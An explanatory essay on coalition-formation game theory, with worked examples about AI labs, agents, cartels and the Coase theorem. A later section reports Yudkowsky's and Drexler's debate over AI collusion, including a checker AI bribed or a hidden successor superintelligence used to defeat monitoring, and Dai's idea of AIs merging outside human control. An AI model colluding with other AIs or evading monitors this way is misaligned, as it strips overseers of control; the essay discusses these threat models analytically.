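# Coalition formation among AI agents and AI developers: when everyone joins, when blocs form, and which is better

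## Coalitions, their worth, and the two questions asked of them

Coalition formation is the part of game theory concerned with which groups form when several parties could gain by working together and are free to make agreements, and how each group shares what it earns. Economists have used the theory to study cartels, customs unions, political parties and the funding of public goods. In artificial intelligence, the parties may be AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and may deal with other such programs. They may also be the companies that develop AI systems, which could agree on common safety tests or on how fast to develop them. In both cases, all the parties may join one group, they may split into rival groups, or some may stay alone.

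Many economists presume that bargaining brings everyone into one coalition, because any unclaimed gain gives the parties a reason to make another deal. Others have found cases where perfectly rational parties stop at smaller groups. Sometimes several groups produce more than a single large one would, so nothing is lost if the large one never forms. It is easy to confuse whether everyone will join with whether it would be best if everyone did, and much of the theory's vocabulary helps to distinguish the two questions.

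### Parties, coalitions and worth

A party is any person, program, firm or state that can enter an agreement and gains or loses by the result. A coalition is a group of parties that can make binding agreements among themselves and act as one towards outsiders. *Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013), a survey for economists, builds on the same idea that members coordinate inside the group, and the group then pursues its own interests against everyone else. A party on its own counts as a coalition of one. The grand coalition contains every party, and a bloc contains more than one party but fewer than all. A coalition structure is a division of all the parties into separate coalitions. Three labs have five possible structures (all together, all apart, or any of the three pairs with the remaining lab alone). Ten labs have 115,975, so the examples here are small.

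An agreement is binding if nobody who signs it can later break it. Ray and Vohra assume that agreements are binding so that they can study how groups form separately from how their rules are enforced. They illustrate the difference with a cartel. Whether the firms will stick to the monopoly price after agreeing on it is an enforcement problem. But a firm that is still negotiating may expect that, if it stays out, the others will form a smaller cartel and leave it as their only competitor, which could be profitable. The full cartel can therefore fail to form even if no firm could break the agreement after signing it.

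The worth of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is the total payoff that the coalition can secure and divide among its members. Payoffs are transferable if the members can split that total however they like. Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games*, a tutorial for researchers who work on software agents, describes this assumption as "every thing has a price". The agents measure all outcomes in one currency, so one agent can pay another to take part. Money serves as this currency fairly well between companies, but less well when what matters to them is prestige or a belief that their own lab ought to be first.

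A game is superadditive if any two separate coalitions are worth at least as much merged as apart. That is,

$$v(S \cup T) \ge v(S) + v(T)$$

whenever $S$ and $T$ have no member in common. The usual defence is that a merged group could always carry on exactly as its two halves did before. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, a set of lecture notes, accepts this for many cases but not for models of matching, where output depends on which abilities come together. Airiau remarks that game theorists mostly assume superadditivity without saying so.

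In a superadditive game the grand coalition always has the highest total, because merging two groups never lowers the total. Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, calls a game cohesive if it has the weaker property that no division of the parties into groups adds up to more than $v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all parties. Suppose one lab alone is worth 2, any pair 3, and all three together 7. This game is not superadditive, because two labs that merge lose 1 between them (perhaps their systems don't fit together until the third lab supplies the missing piece). It is still cohesive, because 7 is more than the 6 that three separate labs would earn and the 5 that a pair and a single lab would earn. But if the labs form the grand coalition one merger at a time, the first merger lowers the total.

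### Efficient, and stable

A coalition structure is efficient if no other structure has a higher total payoff. To find out whether the grand coalition is efficient, then, one only has to add up. Whether it is stable depends on how its members share $v(N)$, because a group that gets too little can walk out. The standard test is the core: the divisions of the grand coalition's worth that no smaller group could improve on by leaving. If party $i$ gets $x_i$, the shares must add up to $v(N)$, and for every coalition $S$

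$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S).$$

If the core is empty, some group has a reason to leave whatever the division.

If a coalition's worth does not depend on what outsiders do, a stable grand coalition is also efficient. A division of $v(N)$ in the core gives every group at least its own worth. Since the shares add up to $v(N)$, no coalition structure can have a total worth greater than $v(N)$. However, an efficient grand coalition can be unstable, even with only three parties.

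### The three-lab game

Three labs, A, B and C, are considering a joint project, such as a shared facility for testing dangerous capabilities. One lab alone cannot build it and is worth 0. Any two can, and the facility is then worth 1. If all three join, it is worth $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small bonus. The numbers come from Ray and Vohra, whose example does not involve labs.

The game is superadditive. When two labs acting alone merge, their combined worth rises from 0 to 1, and adding the third lab raises it to $1 + \varepsilon$, so the grand coalition is the only efficient structure.

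Now try to divide $1 + \varepsilon$. A and B can earn 1 without C, so between them they must receive at least 1. The same goes for A and C, and for B and C. Adding up the three conditions counts every lab twice:

$$2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \ge 3.$$

The shares must therefore total at least 1.5, but the labs have only $1 + \varepsilon$ to divide, so the core is empty whenever the bonus $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

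If the bonus is 0.1, the three labs have 1.1 to share. An equal split gives each lab about 0.37, so A and B get 0.73 together, but they could get 1 by forming a pair without C. If all three instead sign a deal that gives A and B 0.5 each and C the remaining 0.1, C can get 0.4 by offering A 0.6 to drop B. B can then outbid C, and no division prevents further counteroffers. When the bonus is exactly 0.5, the only stable division gives each lab 0.5. When it is larger, more than one division is stable.

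According to Ray, when a coalition's worth depends only on its number of members, as it does here, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition has a higher worth per member than the grand coalition. A pair of labs has a worth of 0.5 per member, and all three together have $(1 + \varepsilon)/3$, which reaches 0.5 when the bonus $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the bonus is smaller, the grand coalition still has the largest total worth, but a pair has more per member, so the core is empty.

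When the core is empty, it doesn't predict what the labs will do. Under some bargaining rules, two of them make a deal and leave out the third. Even when the core isn't empty, negotiators aren't guaranteed to arrive at one of its divisions. Ray calls the core "too black-boxed a concept" for these reasons.

### The Bondareva-Shapley theorem

Adding up the demands of the three pairs is a special case of a general test, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found independently in the 1960s. Give every coalition $S$ a weight $\lambda_S$, zero or more, so that for each party the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such choice of weights,

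$$\sum_{S} \lambda_S \, v(S) \le v(N).$$

Manea interprets the weights as time. Each party has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it could belong to. All members of a coalition $S$ spend the same fraction $\lambda_S$ of their time in it, and the coalition earns that fraction of its worth. The core is empty exactly when the parties could earn more in total under some such division of their time than by spending all of it in the grand coalition.

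If each lab in the three-lab game splits its time equally between the other two, the three pairs each run at half time and together earn $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.5$, while the grand coalition earns $1 + \varepsilon$. This gives the same threshold as before, and no other timetable gives a higher one, because a lab earns nothing while alone.

It is easy to prove that a game with a core passes the test. If a division is in the core, the members of each coalition $S$ together get at least $v(S)$. If we multiply each of these inequalities by its weight and add them, every party's share has a total weight of 1, so the shares sum to $v(N)$ and the weighted worths cannot exceed it. Proving the converse, that a game which passes the test has a core, requires linear programming or a similar tool.

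Game theorists call a game that passes the test balanced. Ray also claims in his notes that every balanced game is superadditive, which is slightly too strong. His argument puts a weight of 1 on each group in some division of all the parties, and this proves only that the game is cohesive. The game with worths 2, 3 and 7 is balanced, because an equal split of the 7 is in its core, but it is not superadditive, because two labs lose value by merging.

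The theorem also covers parties of unequal strength. In Airiau's example, agents A and B together are worth 90, A and C 80, B and C 70, and all three 120. If each pair worked together half the time, the pairs would earn a total of $(90 + 80 + 70)/2 = 120$, exactly what the grand coalition earns. The core therefore contains only one division, with 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C, and any fall in the grand coalition's worth would empty it.

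### The Shapley value

The core rules out divisions that some group would refuse, which may leave many divisions or none. The Shapley value always picks exactly one, according to what each party contributes. Shapley (1967) describes it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. A party's value is the average amount it adds to the worth of those already there, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

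For Airiau's three agents, taking each alone to be worth nothing, there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 35 |

The averages add up to 120, but they differ from the core division of 50, 40 and 30. Under the Shapley value, A and B together receive 85, and they could earn 90 without C. So a division that rewards contribution can break up a grand coalition that a different division would have held together. In the three-lab game, each lab's Shapley value is $(1 + \varepsilon)/3$, an equal split, but no division is stable when the bonus is below 0.5.

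### When outsiders matter

So far, each coalition has had a single worth regardless of what everyone else does, which is often too simple. If most developers agree to slow down, a developer outside the agreement may gain ground, but it may fall behind if they pool their chips and data instead. The gain or loss that a coalition's formation brings to non-members is an outside effect, or externality.

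John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory in 1944, got round the difficulty by assuming that a coalition's worth is what it can secure when outsiders do the worst they can to it. This is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, but Ray and Vohra find it ad hoc at best in most other settings. A cartel, for example, would have to assume that its competitors will flood the market and drive profits to zero, even though this would ruin the competitors too.

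The better tool is a partition function, $v(S, \pi)$, which gives the worth of a coalition $S$ when $\pi$ is the whole coalition structure, so that a coalition's worth can depend on how everyone else is grouped. Chan (2024) uses the same construction. Ray and Vohra illustrate it with three identical firms that choose how much to produce. A cartel behaves like one firm, so profits depend only on the number of independent sellers. A single cartel of all three earns 36, two sellers earn 16 each, and three earn 9 each. A lone firm is therefore worth 16 if the other two have merged and 9 if they haven't, so a single number can't sensibly represent its worth.

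Another of their examples, called the free-rider game below, concerns a public good, something that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it.

| Coalition structure | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 12 each | 36 |
| One alone, two together | 16 for the loner, 7 each for the pair | 30 |
| All apart | 6 each | 18 |

The grand coalition is efficient, but its stability depends on what a party considering leaving expects the others to do. The party gets 12 if it stays, so it will stay if it expects the others to break up as well, which would leave it with 6, and leave if it expects them to remain together, which would give it 16. Ray and Vohra call this the prediction problem. Theorists have often just assumed one reaction or the other, but Ray and Vohra want to derive the reaction from the interests of the parties who remain.

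*Efficiency in coalition games with externalities* (Hafalir, 2007) shows that when there are outside effects, a natural extension of superadditivity no longer guarantees that the grand coalition is efficient. In an invented example, three separate labs earn 4 each, 12 in all. If two of them merge, they earn 9 together and the outsider's earnings drop to 1. If all three merge, they earn 11. Each merger benefits those who take part, since 9 is more than 4 + 4 and 11 is more than 9 + 1. But the total still falls from 12 to 11, because the first merger gains its members 1 while the outsider loses 3. Hafalir proposes a stronger condition that resembles convexity, the property that a party adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one inside it. This condition makes the grand coalition efficient and a suitably defined core non-empty.

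Outside effects also complicate the Shapley value, because what a party adds by joining a coalition then depends on how the parties outside it have grouped themselves. De Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, found that the standard axioms, which give each party a single payoff when there are no outside effects, then give only bounds on that payoff around an "externality-free" value.

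### Why two parties are a special case

Two parties can only join together or stay apart, so there are only two coalition structures. No bloc can form, because a bloc must include more than one party but not all of them.

Manea considers two parties who can divide a total of 1 if they agree, and who get $p$ and $q$ if they don't. The core contains every division that gives them at least $p$ and $q$, so it is non-empty exactly when $p + q \le 1$. The joint deal is efficient under the same condition, so the two questions have the same answer. If $p$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.5, the deal creates a surplus of 0.2. The bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950 picks the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains over no deal. Here it gives each party half the surplus, for final shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Nash took efficiency as an axiom. Manea defends the axiom on the grounds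 that an inefficient outcome is unlikely to last, since it leaves room for renegotiation.

Ray and Vohra reach a similar conclusion in a framework where parties negotiate step by step. If two parties both prefer full cooperation to going their own ways, full cooperation must be the outcome, even when each party's actions affect the other. With only two parties, one that refuses doesn't have to predict how a third would react. The result depends on binding agreements and on each side knowing what the other stands to gain. A negotiator who misjudges the other side's limit can hold out too long and lose a deal that was good for both.

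A third party gives each of the original two someone else to deal with. In the three-lab game, any pair can get 1 by forming its own coalition. If the bonus is below 0.5, the grand coalition cannot give all three pairs enough to stay.

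## The case that bargaining brings everyone in

The idea that parties will keep making deals until no gains are left goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who won a Nobel prize in 1991 partly because of it. It applies to any number of parties, as long as they can easily find one another, negotiate and enforce the result.

### Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray onto his land. The crop on one field sells for 12 dollars and costs 10 to grow, so the farmer makes 2. The cattle destroy 3 dollars' worth of it, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. The cattle-raiser would therefore pay anything below 3 dollars for the farmer to leave the field unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything above 2. At 2.50, each is 50 cents better off. The exact price depends on how shrewdly each bargains.

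Changing who is liable for crop damage doesn't change how many cattle there are. Suppose a third steer would destroy another 3 dollars' worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, adding the steer costs him 3 dollars in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars not to add it, and he gives up that money if he adds it anyway. The steer costs him 3 dollars either way, so he makes the same decision.

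All this assumes that bargaining is free. In a history of the Coase theorem, Medema (2020) separates two claims. The first is that rational parties will use their resources efficiently if deals cost nothing to make, whoever holds the rights at the start. The second is that they will reach the *same* efficient result whoever starts with the rights. This also requires, roughly, that an extra dollar matters as much to a rich party as to a poor one, and that nobody is too poor to pay what something is worth to them.

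The argument about coalitions needs only the claim about efficiency. If the parties have settled on a coalition structure with a total payoff of 30, and another would give 36, someone can propose switching and sharing the extra 6 so that everyone gains. Bargaining should therefore stop only at an efficient structure. If the grand coalition is the only efficient structure, everyone ends up in it. But if separate groups produce more, the same reasoning leads to separate groups.

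### Agents that make deals cheaply

A factory that wanted to strike a deal with 10,000 neighbours would have to find them all, learn what each would accept and get them to sign, which could easily cost more than the deal is worth. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Krier, argues that AI agents could remove most of this cost. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows what they want and can negotiate with millions of others. The agent of a family whose child has asthma asks a high price for letting diesel trucks onto their street, and a truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

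The residents' coalition is a bloc, because the factory isn't in it. But it turns a negotiation among 10,001 parties into one between two, and if there is a gain to share, those two should find a deal that covers everyone.

Getting the residents to agree among themselves is harder. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one owner can hold out for a much higher price. Krier suggests a voluntary club in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same price, he thinks nobody gains by exaggerating.

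This isn't quite right if every owner has to consent. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 50, and the developer is willing to pay 240 in total. The common price must be at least 50, or the third owner will refuse, so the developer pays 150. If the third owner claims to need 70, the developer pays 210 and the deal still goes through. Exaggerating is risky only if it might push the total above 240, and the owner may have a fair idea of that limit. Krier also proposes taxing the price each owner claims and making people who block a project compensate those who lose out as a result. An owner who wants to hold out won't volunteer for either measure, so somebody has to impose them.

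Krier keeps a role for the state, which would enforce the agents' deals through its courts and handle people who can't be bought off, such as someone planning to release a pathogen. He also accepts that the starting rights affect the outcome, since a poor farmer may sell pollution rights at a low price just to get cash. He expects agents to form "flash coalitions" around particular issues rather than one permanent coalition, so bargaining brings in the people an issue affects for as long as it affects them.

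### Merging instead of trading

Parties that trade remain separate, and each may later have a reason to cheat. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an early mailing list on AI, suggested that AIs could avoid this problem. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they then have to pay for negotiating and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other does. They can also merge, but then they have to pay for managers and staff who don't fully serve the owners' interests. Two AIs could build a third AI, hand over everything they own and give it a weighted average of their goals. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ measure how good an outcome is for each of them, the new AI maximises

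$$U = wU_1 + (1-w)U_2,$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The original AIs only have to check, while they are building it, that the new AI will really pursue this goal. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

As long as both goals have some weight, the new AI won't choose a plan if an alternative is better for one of the original AIs and no worse for the other, because the alternative would have a higher $U$. The original AIs still have to bargain over $w$, because a higher $w$ favours the first AI. But once they have merged, neither can go back on the deal.

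Merging could hold together even a grand coalition whose core is empty. In the three-lab game with a bonus of 0.1, some pair can always do better by leaving any agreement among all three. Suppose the three labs are AIs, and A and B merge on equal terms. C can no longer lure A away from B. The merged AI can earn 1 by itself and 1.1 with C, so cooperating with C adds 0.1. If the merged AI and C split that gain equally, all three end up in one coalition, with A and B each getting the equivalent of 0.525 and C getting only 0.05. With more AIs, each merger leaves one fewer party, until the last two merge.

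The mergers could stall if every AI would rather be the last to join, as in the free-rider game. Dai also saw that they could stop when two groups remain. AIs that can't merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that everyone does so. The last two groups would have no third party to check them, so they may stay apart. All of this assumes that one AI can verify what another has built.

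Dai considered what this would mean for humans in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws among themselves as with people. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace with one another. He added that an AI humans can shut down or change probably couldn't merge with one they can't. A developer that keeps its AI under human control might therefore keep it out of the coalition and make it less competitive.

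### What a leaver has to foresee

A party may prefer to stay outside the grand coalition if the others will keep cooperating without it. The best formal reply is that the others might stop cooperating if it stays out. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, show this with three firms that sell the same product and could form a cartel.

Each firm has a cost of $c$ per unit, and the market price is $A - bx$ when the firms sell $x$ units in total. If there are $n$ independent sellers, and each chooses the output that is best for it given what the others produce, each seller earns

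$$\frac{K}{(n+1)^2}, \qquad \text{where } K = \frac{(A-c)^2}{b}.$$

A cartel counts as one seller. $K$ depends only on the market, and $K = 144$ gives the profits of 36, 16 and 9 in the earlier cartel example.

| Coalition structure | Profit of each seller | Profit of each firm, if members share equally |
|---|---|---|
| All three in a cartel | K/4 | K/12 |
| One alone, two together | K/9 | K/9 for the loner, K/18 for each of the pair |
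| All apart | K/16 | K/16 |

At least one member of the full cartel earns no more than K/12. If it leaves and the other two stay together, its profit rises to K/9. But the other two then have only K/9 between them, so one of them gets at most K/18 and can get K/16 by leaving as well. All three firms are then separate and each earns K/16, which is less than K/12. A firm that foresees this stays, so the cartel is stable as long as every member gets at least K/16.

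A member that expected the worst from the other two if it left would accept any share of the cartel's profit, however small. Ray and Vohra call this "clearly absurd". They instead assume that a member considering leaving expects the others to follow their own interests. They quote the game theorists Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, who thought that anyone forming a link with another party would ask, "Where will it all lead?"

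The answer depends on the payoffs. In the free-rider game, the two left behind do better by staying together, so the one who leaves gains. The cartel result also depends on there being few firms. By the same formula, an equal share of a six-firm cartel is K/24. If one firm leaves, the other five get K/45 each by staying together and K/49 each by splitting up. They stay together and the leaver gets K/9, so the full cartel fails. None of the five would gain by leaving too, because the remaining four would then split up and the second leaver would get only K/49.

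### The gamma-core

In the 1990s Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens built the break-up into a version of the core, for countries negotiating over pollution. In their gamma-core, a group that considers leaving expects everyone else to separate, with each remaining party doing what is best for itself. The group's worth is therefore

$$v_\gamma(S) = v(S, \pi_S),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the coalition structure in which the members of $S$ are together and everyone else is alone. The gamma-core contains every division of the grand coalition's worth that gives each group at least this much. Chander and Tulkens proved that it is non-empty in their pollution model.

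When countries cooperate to cut pollution, those outside the agreement benefit too, so a country that leaves is worst off if all the others then act alone. If cooperation harmed outsiders instead, as when some labs pool their chips to get ahead of the rest, the equivalent worst-case assumption would be that everyone else stays together.

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, later argued that when some members leave a coalition, it is in the remaining members' interest to break up. In his example, three identical countries each benefit from their own production but are harmed by the emissions of all three.

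| Coalition structure | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/3 each | 1 |
| One alone, two together | 3/8 for the loner, 1/8 each for the pair | 5/8 |
| All apart | 0 each | 0 |

If one country leaves, the other two seem better off staying together, since 1/8 is more than the 0 they would get apart. The leaver then gets 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 it would get in the grand coalition. Chander objects that this treats the pair's break-up as final. Three separate countries can still negotiate, and all of them would gain by forming the grand coalition. The pair should therefore break up, get nothing for a while and wait for the leaver to return, after which each country gets 1/3.

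He models this as a game with endless rounds. In each round, every country says whether it will join. If all agree, the grand coalition forms. If any refuses, the others are expected not to form a smaller coalition, and all three try again in the next round. A payoff one round later is worth $\beta$ times as much as the same payoff now, where $\beta$ is less than 1. After a refusal, the two willing countries can take 1/8 each as a pair, or wait for 1/3 each, which is worth $\beta/3$ now. Waiting is better if $\beta$ is above 3/8, so they don't need much patience. The country that refused would have done better to join at once, because refusing only delayed its own payoff.

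However, the pair gains by waiting only if the leaver comes back. If the leaver can convince the pair that it never will, they have to choose between 1/8 and 0 and should stay together. The game also has other equilibria. Chander favours the efficient one because identical countries can all work out that it is best for everyone. He claims that the gamma-core result extends to unequal countries if they can pay one another. But the efficient equilibrium is a much less obvious choice when one country is stronger than the others or has already left.

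Chander cites the treaty banning nuclear tests, which can take effect only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. He was writing almost a decade after the treaty opened for signature, and that rule had not yet brought them all in. He also asked whether other countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement on greenhouse gases, after the United States refused to take part. They didn't, contrary to what the gamma-core assumes, and the protocol took effect without the United States in February 2005.

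### A coalition of AIs without humans

Bargaining might also bring in only those who are able to bargain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a well-known version of this claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He imagines 20 superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, that have different goals and share the world with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humans, because they can work out what the others will do from each other's code, or from good guesses about it. Humans can't do this reliably, so they can't take part.

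For the same reason, Yudkowsky doubts that people could control AIs by having one monitor another. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the designs. Or it can hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, an arrangement close to Dai's merger.

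The 20 AIs are a bloc that contains every party except humanity. Coase's reasoning implies that they should make a deal with humanity too if both sides could gain. If Yudkowsky is right, humans can't tell which promises an AI will keep, and easy communication doesn't remove that obstacle to bargaining. The AIs would also have little reason to offer a deal if they could take what they wanted.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that AIs need not all collude, even if they are superintelligent. He was thinking mainly of systems in which some AIs propose answers to questions and others check them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. The people who build the system can make collusion harder by using many AIs with different training and competing objectives,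 restricting how they communicate, and giving each AI its tasks without any memory of earlier ones. Krier's agents would have few of these safeguards, because their purpose is to find one another and make deals.

Having many checkers helps most when any one of them can expose the rest. Suppose each of ten checkers would stay silent about a bad design with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, all ten stay silent only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If they are copies of one AI and always decide alike, that rises to 90%. So Drexler's proposal needs checkers that differ from one another, and he accepts that several copies should count as one source for some purposes.

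Yudkowsky replied that if 20 AIs much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to think people could keep them from cooperating. He accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted they could do enough to stop someone else from building stronger, more dangerous ones. Drexler thought AIs limited to particular tasks could still help people plan and build strong defences in advance.

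Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly over whether people can control the conditions under which AIs bargain. Coase's argument requires parties that can find each other, make offers and rely on the agreements they reach, and Drexler wants builders to make all of this difficult. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to reach agreements anyway, by reasoning about what the others would do. Drexler answers that AIs capable of such reasoning would also realise that some of the others had been set up to catch them, so trying to collude would be risky.

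## The case that rational parties stop at smaller blocs

By Coase's argument, parties will leave no gain unclaimed if they all know what each of them stands to gain, contracts cost nothing, and nobody can break a signed agreement. Ray and Vohra (1997) disagreed in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*. In their model, all the parties start in one bloc, and any group may leave permanently to form its own. Members of a bloc can make any binding agreement with each other, but they have no agreement with other blocs, and any bloc may split again. A group that is thinking of leaving therefore has to predict which blocs will exist once all the splitting has ended.

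With three or more parties, Ray and Vohra found games in which all the agreements that survive these threats are inefficient, and remain so after small changes to the payoffs. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully refute Coase's argument, because the parties in their model can split up but not merge again. In later work they let the parties propose coalitions to one another, and the grand coalition still often failed to form. They say this happens because a party that proposes a coalition must pay the others to join, and because each coalition affects the parties outside it.

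### The price of inviting everyone

In the three-lab game, any two labs can build a testing facility worth 1, and including the third adds only a small bonus $\varepsilon$. Suppose a lottery picks one lab to organise the project, and that lab can invite one or both of the others. The members, including the organiser, split a fraction $k$ of the worth equally, and the organiser keeps the rest, so a higher $k$ means a more equal split. Ray and Vohra give the value of $k$ above which the organiser invites only one lab instead of both.

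In a coalition of $s$ labs with worth $v$, the organiser gets $(1-k)v + kv/s$. That comes to $(1+\varepsilon)(1 - 2k/3)$ if it invites both labs, and $1 - k/2$ if it invites one. So it invites both when

$$(1+\varepsilon)\left(1 - \tfrac{2k}{3}\right) \ge 1 - \tfrac{k}{2}.$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in $k$ gives $\varepsilon \ge k(1+4\varepsilon)/6$, or

$$k \le \frac{6\varepsilon}{1 + 4\varepsilon}.$$

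With a bonus of 0.2, the limit is $1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67.

| Fraction split equally, $k$ | Organiser's payoff with one partner | Organiser's payoff with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The third lab adds 0.2 in every row. But under an equal split, the organiser has to give away 0.8 to get both labs and only 0.5 to get one. An organiser who could keep nearly everything would include both labs, which is efficient, however unfair the result. When the bonus reaches 0.5, the limit on $k$ rises to 1, so everyone joins even under an equal split. The core also becomes non-empty at this bonus.

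### The per-head condition

So far $k$ has been assumed without explanation. In actual bargaining, an invited party's share depends on what it could get by refusing. Ray and Vohra derive that share for any number of parties whose coalitions have fixed worths.

One party proposes a coalition and a division of its worth. If everyone invited accepts, the coalition forms and can never change. If someone refuses, a round passes, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by $\delta$. The party that refused makes the next proposal with probability $\mu$. Otherwise, each of the other parties is equally likely to make it.

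Suppose that all $n$ parties plan to propose the grand coalition, and let $m$ be the least that a party will accept. A party that refuses may become the next proposer, in which case it pays $m$ to each of the others and keeps the rest. Otherwise it receives another offer of $m$. It is indifferent between accepting and refusing when

$$m = \delta\left[\mu\big(v(N) - (n-1)m\big) + (1-\mu)m\right],$$

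which gives

$$m = \frac{\delta\mu\, v(N)}{1 - \delta + \delta\mu n}.$$

As the parties become more patient, $\delta$ approaches 1 and $m$ approaches $v(N)/n$, an equal share. This holds for any positive $\mu$, however small.

Now let a proposer consider inviting only a smaller group $S$ with $s$ members. It gives up $v(N) - v(S)$ of worth, but it saves $n - s$ payments of about $v(N)/n$ each. It will stick with the grand coalition only if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to

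$$\frac{v(N)}{n} \ge \frac{v(S)}{s}.$$

So when the parties are patient and agreements are irreversible, the grand coalition can form at once, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition is worth more per member. This condition is also sufficient under two common procedures, one in which the party that refused a proposal always makes the next one, and one in which every party has the same chance of proposing.

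In the three-lab game with a bonus of 0.2, each lab would accept about 0.4. A proposer keeps 0.4 if it invites both others and 0.6 if it invites only one, so the plan to include everyone fails and two labs form a pair. If the lab that refuses always proposes next, the two partners split their total of 1 almost equally. If every lab has the same chance of proposing, each expects a third before the draw and will accept slightly less than that to avoid waiting another round, so the proposer keeps a little more than two thirds. The lab outside the pair gets nothing under either rule.

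When the proposer is random and the bonus is between a third and a half, proposers sometimes form a pair and sometimes invite all three labs. If everyone planned to form pairs, the third lab would join for about a third, which is less than it adds, so a proposer would gain by including it. If everyone planned to include all three, the third lab would demand more than it adds, so a proposer would gain by leaving it out. Proposers therefore have to randomise, and with a bonus of 0.4 and very patient labs, they invite everyone half the time.

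Parties can prefer a smaller bloc even when they aren't especially patient. In an example from *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero 2021), any pair is worth 8, all three parties together are worth 9, and each is equally likely to propose. If all three always joined, each would expect 3 and would accept $3\delta$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. A proposer would keep $9 - 6\delta$ by inviting both of the others and $8 - 3\delta$ by inviting one, so it does better with one whenever $\delta$ is above a third.

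When the parties differ in strength, the per-head condition can fail even though the core isn't empty. In Airiau's example, agents A, B and C earn 120 together, and the division 50, 40 and 30 is stable. But A and B earn 90 as a pair, or 45 per head, while the grand coalition earns 40 per head. If each agent would accept about 40, A can keep about 50 by inviting only B but about 40 by inviting both, so the bargaining doesn't lead to the stable division.

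Letting some parties propose more often than others, as Montero does, can help the grand coalition form. If it always forms, each party's expected payoff is its probability of proposing times $v(N)$. With patient parties, these payoffs must lie in the core, calculated using what each smaller coalition would earn after the outsiders react. If A proposed with probability 5/12, B with 4/12 and C with 3/12, their expected payoffs would be 50, 40 and 30, and no proposer would gain by leaving anyone out, whereas with equal probabilities the grand coalition would not always form.

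A simpler fix is to require every proposal to include everyone still negotiating. Some bargaining models have this rule and reach the efficient outcome. However, the rule removes the parties' freedom to choose their partners, and Coase's argument was supposed to hold for parties with that freedom.

### The empty-core objection to Coase

In 1981, the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued against Coase with an example that has an empty core. In it, smoke from two factories, A and B, raises the costs of a laundry, C.

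| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | 3,000 |
| B alone | 8,000 |
| C alone | 24,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 |
| All three | 40,000 |

Suppose all three parties agree to split 40,000, with 4,750 for A, 9,750 for B and 25,500 for C. If each pair worked together half the time instead, the pairs would earn 41,000 in total, so by the Bondareva-Shapley test the core is empty. B and C get 35,250 together under the agreement, but they could drop A and earn 36,000, with 10,000 for B and 26,000 for C. That would leave A with 3,000, so A could offer C 27,000 to switch and keep 4,000 for itself. B could then offer A 5,000 to switch, and so on. Vind (1992) reports in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* that Aivazian and Callen concluded that the Coase theorem cannot be proved for a game whose core is empty.

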